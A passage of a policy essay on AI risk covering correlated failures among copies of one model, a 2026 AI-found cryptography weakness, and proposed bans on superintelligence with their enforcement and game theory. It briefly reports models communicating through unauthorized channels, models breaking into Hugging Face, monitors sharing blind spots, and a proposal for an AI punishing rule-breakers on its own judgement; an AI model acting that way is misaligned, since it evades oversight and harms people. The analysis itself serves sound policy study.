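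Suppose a million agents run on the same model, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster in a given year. By the earlier formula, the risk of at least one disaster that year is 63 per cent. Suppose instead there is a 1 per cent chance that training left a hidden flaw in the model, and that each copy has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster if the flaw exists and no chance otherwise. The average chance for each copy is still one in a million, but the risk of at least one disaster is only about 1 per cent.

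But if the flaw exists, about 100 copies will act within the year. A disaster that required 50 separate acts would almost never happen with independent agents, but would have about a 1 per cent chance with copies that might share the flaw.

Real agents fall between these cases. Copies share weights but receive different instructions and tools, and people with different aims use them. Copies may also influence one another. OpenAI says the models in the July incident communicated through unauthorized channels, which could link the behaviour of agents that would otherwise have acted separately.

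How to count actors depends on the danger. For a flaw that comes from training, the relevant number is closer to the number of distinct models, plus any versions that others have substantially modified. For deliberate misuse, it is the number of people who can give the instructions. Someone with 10,000 agents can do far more than someone working alone, but is still only one person who has to be willing to misuse them.

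Shared weights also make flaws easier for a host to fix, because it can replace every copy it runs within hours of discovering one. Each holder of an open-weight model has to replace its copies separately, and some won't. But if a developer uses copies of a model to monitor other copies, the monitoring copies will probably share some of the same blind spots.

### The cryptography dispute

Restraint should be easiest when only two or three companies can do something dangerous. Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private, provided a test of this in 2026.

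In July, Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model. One weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The internet is moving to "post-quantum" methods, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The cryptographer Matthew Green thought the timing was ideal because it is better to find flaws in these methods before everyone depends on them (quoted in Willison, 2026).

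By December the companies had become more guarded. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request that would let small teams continue in close coordination with the agency. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that somebody had made a new and valid discovery but saw no immediate danger.

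On 5 December the rivals OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that each had independently found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the methods that protect the internet. They had promptly told the government, and they said the post-quantum standards were unaffected. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*, they were restricting access to the findings, keeping their methods secret and adding safeguards so that their models would not help anyone develop such attacks. They did not announce a pause, and wrote that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took those words as a sign that the work was continuing.

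Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argued that the encryption weaknesses had always been in the mathematics, so anybody with good enough tools might find them, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*.

The objection is stronger the closer the followers are to the leaders. Suppose ten laboratories could look for a certain weakness, and each has a 20 per cent chance of finding it within a year. The chance that at least one finds it is 89 per cent, and if the two leaders stop looking, it falls only to 83 per cent. Now suppose the two leaders each have a 50 per cent chance and the other eight have 5 per cent each. The chance that at least one finds it is then 83 per cent if all ten look and 34 per cent if the leaders stop. In the second case, a pause by the leaders would prevent or delay many discoveries.

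A pause would also create a risk that these figures don't include. A hostile government could find the weakness first, and nobody else would know to replace their encryption. Because of the discovery, the companies now aim to move their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027. They had planned to do this several years from now.

That leaves up to seven months, and the best open-weight models trail the released frontier by about three to seven months. The companies made their discoveries with unreleased models, so their real lead is probably longer, and a model that matches their models' benchmark scores may not be able to do the same cryptanalysis. Secrecy may therefore last long enough to protect OpenAI and Anthropic themselves, but it is less likely to last until every hospital, bank and power company has changed its systems.

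Like the physicists who censored their work in 1940, the companies are continuing their research but withholding the results. This agreement was comparatively easy to arrange because it needed only two companies, both are American, and neither gains much by publishing an attack on the internet's security. The companies and the NSA can't ask a laboratory they don't know about to do the same.

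## Proposals to ban superintelligence everywhere

OpenAI and Anthropic could keep their cryptographic discoveries secret partly because neither had much to gain from publishing them. They have far more to gain from building more capable AI, and so do their rivals. Some campaigners and legislators therefore want a law that stops everyone from building superintelligence.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep control of it, and the public strongly supported building it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, President Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Such different people could all sign partly because the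 letter was very short and didn't specify who would enforce the ban. Three longer texts address that question.

### The three texts

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it with a parliamentary lawyer, and ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a national ban as a first step towards an international agreement. The draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage British security by overpowering or evading the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

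Nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition, so the draft also restricts "precursors". Suppliers of computing power might have to record who uses it, how much they use and, if known, why. Developers would have to take precautions against improving an AI's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop weapons without meaningful human direction. Deliberately working to automate AI research would be a crime in itself. These rules would also bind the government, unlike Roosevelt's hypothetical ban on nuclear physics.

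In the United States, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also includes AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. The pause would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice that number.

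The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, published a draft treaty in November 2025 for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and require monitoring of runs above 10²². It would also forbid research that might make superintelligence possible with less computing power.

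| | Sobel's bill (ControlAI's draft) | Sanders and Casar's bill | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | AI that could overpower or evade the British state | AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction |
| Other forbidden acts | Deliberately improving skills such as hacking; automating AI research | Training or modifying large systems during the pause | Training above 10²⁴ operations; some research |
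| Enforcement | Suppliers' records, inspections, orders to stop | A new department that monitors AI systems and supervises the destruction of superintelligence | Registered chips in monitored buildings, inspections |
| Heaviest penalty | Life in prison; for companies, £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company | National law for individuals; sanctions or force against states |
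| Other countries | Ministers must seek a worldwide ban, but the offences cover only activity in Britain | The government must pursue agreements and use measures such as export controls | Members may act against outsiders |

### Where they stood in December 2026

The British government refused to support Sobel's bill, though *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that it was exploring narrower measures on national security. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham asking him to change his mind and use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a treaty, according to *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026).

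The Commons was due to debate the principles of Sobel's bill for the first time, at second reading, on Friday 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed it twelfth of 28 private members' bills that day. The House takes such bills in order and normally stops in the early afternoon. After that, a single objection blocks any bill it has not reached. With the government opposed, the bill almost certainly made no progress. It was not among the 28 bills that UK Parliament listed for 4 December.

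Backbenchers' bills rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that MPs often use them to put pressure on the government. Sobel argues that this one would force ministers to reckon with the threat. Burnham later told MPs that AI might soon develop itself with little or no human involvement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries, under which humans would keep control of AI, developers would report risks and incidents, and independent experts would check their work. The compact would not ban superintelligence as such. The G20 leaders meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

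Sanders and Casar formally introduced their bills on 23 and 24 September, and both went to committees. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends in January, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive the legislation in the new Congress. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the legislation was unlikely to get far because it conflicted with the policy of the Trump administration and of the Republicans who then controlled Congress.

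No government has adopted the MIRI treaty. Its drafters acknowledged when they published it that the political will did not exist.

### Why supporters want the ban to cover everyone

Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, argues in Persuasion that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so only a worldwide prohibition would be enough. The leading companies are trying to build AI that is far more capable than people and acts without human direction. He says nobody knows how to control such a system, because developers train AI on huge amounts of data instead of writing its rules line by line, and they understand little of what results. It could overpower any country's security forces. Even if one scientist solved the control problem, another company or country could build a superintelligence without using the solution.

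This argument uses all six premises of the general case for a universal restriction. Superintelligence would be a single-use harm, since one uncontrolled system could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The premise that somebody will eventually perform the act is easier to defend here than for engineered disease, because several rich companies are openly trying to build superintelligence and could cause a catastrophe without wanting one if they are wrong about their ability to control it. This is a case of the unilateralist's curse in which the actors also stand to make enormous profits. On defences, Miotti argues that AI is improving much faster than methods for understanding and controlling it.

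A calculation shows why supporters are not satisfied with a national ban. Suppose ten companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of building a superintelligence in the next few years. The chance that at least one does so is 65 per cent. A British ban that stopped one of them would lower this to 61 per cent, and an American ban that stopped five would lower it to 41 per cent. The American ban might lower it further, because it would also slow the companies that learn from the leaders.

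The least certain premise is that superintelligence would be catastrophic, and the evidence for it is mostly expert opinion. Evan Hubinger, who works on making Anthropic's models safe, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and Hinton has given 10 to 20 per cent for AI wiping out humanity. These are personal judgements that nobody can check against past cases. The people who make them know the technology well, but an AI company can benefit from making its product sound powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to resemble earlier technologies, reject the premise altogether.

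Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that leaving the rest of AI alone would limit the ban's downsides, and that work for science, defence and economic competitiveness should continue. Whether that work could continue depends on what exactly the law prohibits.

### How authorities would enforce it

Enforcement would start with chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Nvidia in the United States designs most of these chips. Governments could require these companies to record every sale, much as inspectors account for enriched uranium.

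The MIRI draft would then require the owner of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were released in 2022, to keep them in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost several hundred thousand dollars. At typical efficiency they would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so an owner just under the limit could hardly break the training rule. With 1,600 chips, the same run would take about 18 days. It would therefore matter little if inspectors missed a few small groups of chips, but they would have to find any hidden warehouse full of them.

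Large data centres are hard to hide because they use as much power as a small city. Miotti cites the Federation of American Scientists, which used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. But satellite images can only locate the building, because a data centre that serves customers looks much the same from above as one that trains a forbidden model.

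Inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training. The developer would hand over a record of the training, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the calculation to check that the snapshots matched the record. A chip could also help prove its location. A trusted computer sends it a message, and the chip replies using a secret key. If the reply arrives within ten milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, because no signal travels faster than light. Owners might extract the key or tamper with the chip, and no government has yet relied on such methods to enforce a treaty against another great power.

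ControlAI's draft would let British inspectors enter business premises, copy records and test AI systems. They could bar the company from watching the tests or keeping the results, which would make it harder to train a model just to pass. The draft would also protect whistleblowers and reduce the liability of people who report their own accidental violation or help expose someone else's. Insiders exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme when outsiders could not, so these provisions might matter as much as the inspections.

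Export controls would limit supplies to countries outside the agreement. Smuggling and rented data centres already weaken American controls on chips, but governments can cut off access to a hosted model much faster than they can cut off the supply of chips. Miotti says that in 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models, which forced the company to disable both.

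### What happens as training gets cheaper

Miotti concedes that chips and training methods will improve, and that within a few years building a superintelligence might take so few resources that no one could monitor it. Terrorists and other small groups might then be able to build one.

How soon depends on how much computing power superintelligence needs, which nobody knows. Suppose it would take 10²⁷ operations today. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that better methods were reducing the computing power needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations would be enough after a little over six years, and the treaty's limit on training would no longer prevent it. If a ban on research slowed the reduction to one-third a year, the limit would hold for about 17 years. The MIRI draft forbids some research for this reason, but that is much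 harder to enforce than a limit on data centres, because a researcher can have an idea at home and test it on a few chips.

Governments could lower the limit as methods improved, but then they would have to watch more people. Even 10²⁴ operations is not a large amount for a company. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about three times as many for a model it released in December 2024, and put the cost of the final training run at less than $6 million. ControlAI's draft would not let British inspectors enter private homes, which is reasonable while training needs a warehouse full of chips. If training ever needed only a home computer, enforcement would begin to resemble Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon.

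On these assumptions, a ban enforced through the chip supply would therefore work for perhaps one or two decades, not permanently. That fits the October 2025 letter and the MIRI treaty, which both allow the prohibition to end once the work is safe. It fits less well with the Sanders and Casar bill, which makes the prohibition permanent.

### Punishing those who defect

A state that secretly built a superintelligence it could control might gain an enormous advantage, so the agreement would have to deter cheating. Miotti suggests that members respond to a superintelligence project outside the agreement with export controls, sanctions and cooperation between intelligence services. Under ControlAI's draft, British ministers would have to seek a treaty with measures to induce non-members to join, as the Montreal Protocol's trade rules did.

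If sanctions failed, the MIRI draft would allow members to sabotage a dangerous project or attack its data centres. This threat might deter a small state, but carrying it out against a nuclear power could start the kind of war that other treaties try to prevent. A government that expects its rivals to avoid that risk may not believe the threat.

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes that a future superintelligence could itself enforce an agreement on superintelligence. Governments, companies and the public would declare in advance that anyone who breaks the agreement should lose more than they gained by breaking it. The declaration would be so widely known that developers could hardly keep it out of an AI's training data. A superintelligence that shared ordinary human values would understand that its makers had cheated, and could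 withhold rewards from them or even punish them.

Suppose the penalty is *k* times what the cheat gains, and the cheat believes there is a probability *r* that the AI will impose it. Cheating is worthwhile only if *r* is less than 1/*k*. If the penalty equals the gain, even a 90 per cent chance of punishment leaves a reason to cheat. If it is four times the gain, any chance above 25 per cent deters cheating, which is why Manheim wants the punishment to be out of proportion.

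A developer might respond by building an AI that obeys its makers and ignores promises made to anyone else. Manheim considers this self-defeating, because its makers shouldn't trust a system with no regard for commitments either. But the people most likely to cheat are those most confident of controlling their AI, and they will set *r* close to zero. Training an AI to punish people on its own judgement would also be dangerous if it were wrong about who had cheated. Manheim claims only a marginal effect on incentives. The idea is attractive because it needs less unanimity than a treaty, since even a developer who never signed anything would have to worry about how its own system might react.

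### What opponents say

The British government explained its position most clearly in a related dispute, when some members of the House of Lords wanted ministers to have a last-resort power to shut down AI systems or data centres. According to Mondaq, the Cabinet Office replied that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere. This is a fair criticism of a purely national ban, but a weaker one of Sobel's bill, which would require the government to seek a worldwide ban. It also gives no reason to avoid negotiations.

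In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a signatory of the October letter points out that Labour's manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful models. More than a year after the election, the government still had not introduced a bill.

#### Definitions that may catch existing systems

TechRadar notes that computers have long exceeded people at specialized tasks, so regulators would have to decide when improvement across many tasks has gone too far. The American bill makes this especially difficult because it would ban AI that merely matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. Current models already match or exceed most people at many kinds of mathematics, programming and writing. A prosecutor could argue that they are superintelligent under the bill, which is surely not how most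 people use the word.

The British definition avoids this, since no current system can defeat the armed forces. But the draft treats any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill as helping to develop superintelligence, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had acquired one such skill. Anyone who deliberately made the next version better at hacking would risk prosecution, even if they did it to test a company's defences.

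Supporters can reply that drawing the line early is safer, as Oehm argues for mirror life. The MIRI treaty has the clearest line, because inspectors can count operations more easily than they can judge intelligence. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable as methods improve.

#### Loss of benefits

Sobel told Parliament that AI promises vast benefits for science, medicine and prosperity. But useful skills are hard to separate from dangerous ones. An AI that becomes better at programming usually becomes better at hacking too. ControlAI's draft would require developers to manage abilities that might carry over into a precursor skill, and those could include much of what makes a model useful. The American pause would forbid developers to modify covered systems. Read literally, this rule might stop them from retraining a model to remove a dangerous fault.

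Giving up superintelligence itself could also mean losing lives that it would have saved. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a safe superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths. A delay of 20 years would then lead to 120 million more deaths, equal to 1.5 per cent of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points. Somebody who accepts Hinton's estimate could easily believe that it would, but somebody who thinks the whole risk is one in a thousand could not.

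#### Concentrated power

ControlAI's draft would give the Home Secretary considerable power. If a precursor skill approached a dangerous level, the minister could order a developer to stop work for up to six months, even if the developer had broken no rule. The minister could renew the order, and Parliament would receive the reasons for each renewal but would not vote on it. An international authority that controlled advanced chips would have influence over every economy that depended on them.

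Supporters of a ban see a worse concentration of power in the companies. MeriTalk quotes Sanders as saying that humanity's future cannot be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Both sides have a point, but the danger of abuse by officials would grow as training became cheaper, because inspectors would have to watch more people.

### "We will slow if others do"

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It argued that the world might become less safe if one careful developer stopped while less careful ones continued. The new policy still provided for a delay if Anthropic led the field and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

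Seven months later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns* reports that Amodei feared AI might, within six to twelve months, be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. He wanted the industry to slow down enough for safety work to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly agreed, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", according to The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026). Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November, Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that the whole industry would probably have to depart from its "default path".

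Anthropic's two positions are consistent if a company achieves little by stopping alone but a lot if its rivals stop too. Suppose a company values the outcome at 10 if it and its rival both slow down, 4 if both race, 8 if it races while the rival slows, and 0 if it slows while the rival races. It does better by slowing only if it thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to slow too. With four rivals, any one of which could undermine the arrangement, a 90 per cent chance that each will slow is not quite enough, because the chance that all four will is 66 per cent if they decide independently.

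Inspections and penalties give each company better evidence about the others and make racing less rewarding. If penalties reduced the value of racing against a slower rival from 8 to 5, then to justify slowing down, the company would need only a 44 per cent chance that its rival would do the same. But if winning the race were worth 12, more than the value of a joint slowdown, the company would race whatever it expected its rival to do, so its promise to slow if others do would be worthless without enforcement.

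Conditional promises can also leave every company waiting for another to go first, as countries have done with the nuclear test ban. An agreement could avoid this by taking effect for all members at once, after enough leading developers had signed. Competition law may discourage companies from arranging this among themselves, which is one reason for a government to do it.

Sanders's office complained that AI companies had talked of pausing without taking meaningful steps to do so. Miotti's more basic objection is that going more slowly towards superintelligence still leads there. This objection holds if nobody ever learns to control superintelligence. But if safety research can succeed, a slower pace would give it the time it needs. TechRadar reports that OpenAI has described gradually raising the limit on AI's abilities as safety techniques improve. In his November essay, Amodei proposed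 that legislation include testing, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development. These would be useful under either view, but a regulator would still have to be willing to say no at some point.

### Washington and Beijing

President Trump dismissed the calls to slow down. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We're leading China in AI." An executive order rules out requiring companies to get a license before they release new models, though it includes measures against national security risks. Vice President J.D. Vance has sounded more worried, telling companies to stop if they are "building Frankenstein".

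China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay by criticizing fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition". President Xi Jinping has said that AI will "always remain under human control". He may have meant this as a goal or a prediction. If he believes that Chinese developers can keep control of a superintelligence, he has less reason to forgo building one, and Miotti's claim that no country would benefit from building it will not persuade him.

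In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on something narrower than a ban, affirming that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 but did not agree to prohibit superintelligence, and the two governments have not done so since. In June 2026 Miotti found "minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation".

The chip supply also makes agreement harder to reach. Supporters of a ban see an advantage in the fact that the United States and its partners control the most important suppliers. But China might see an authority that relied on those suppliers the way Stalin saw the Baruch Plan, as an international body that its rival would dominate. American companies are also ahead, so a freeze might preserve their lead. China is building its own chip industry, and the more it succeeds, the less any ban could rely on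 cutting off its supplies.
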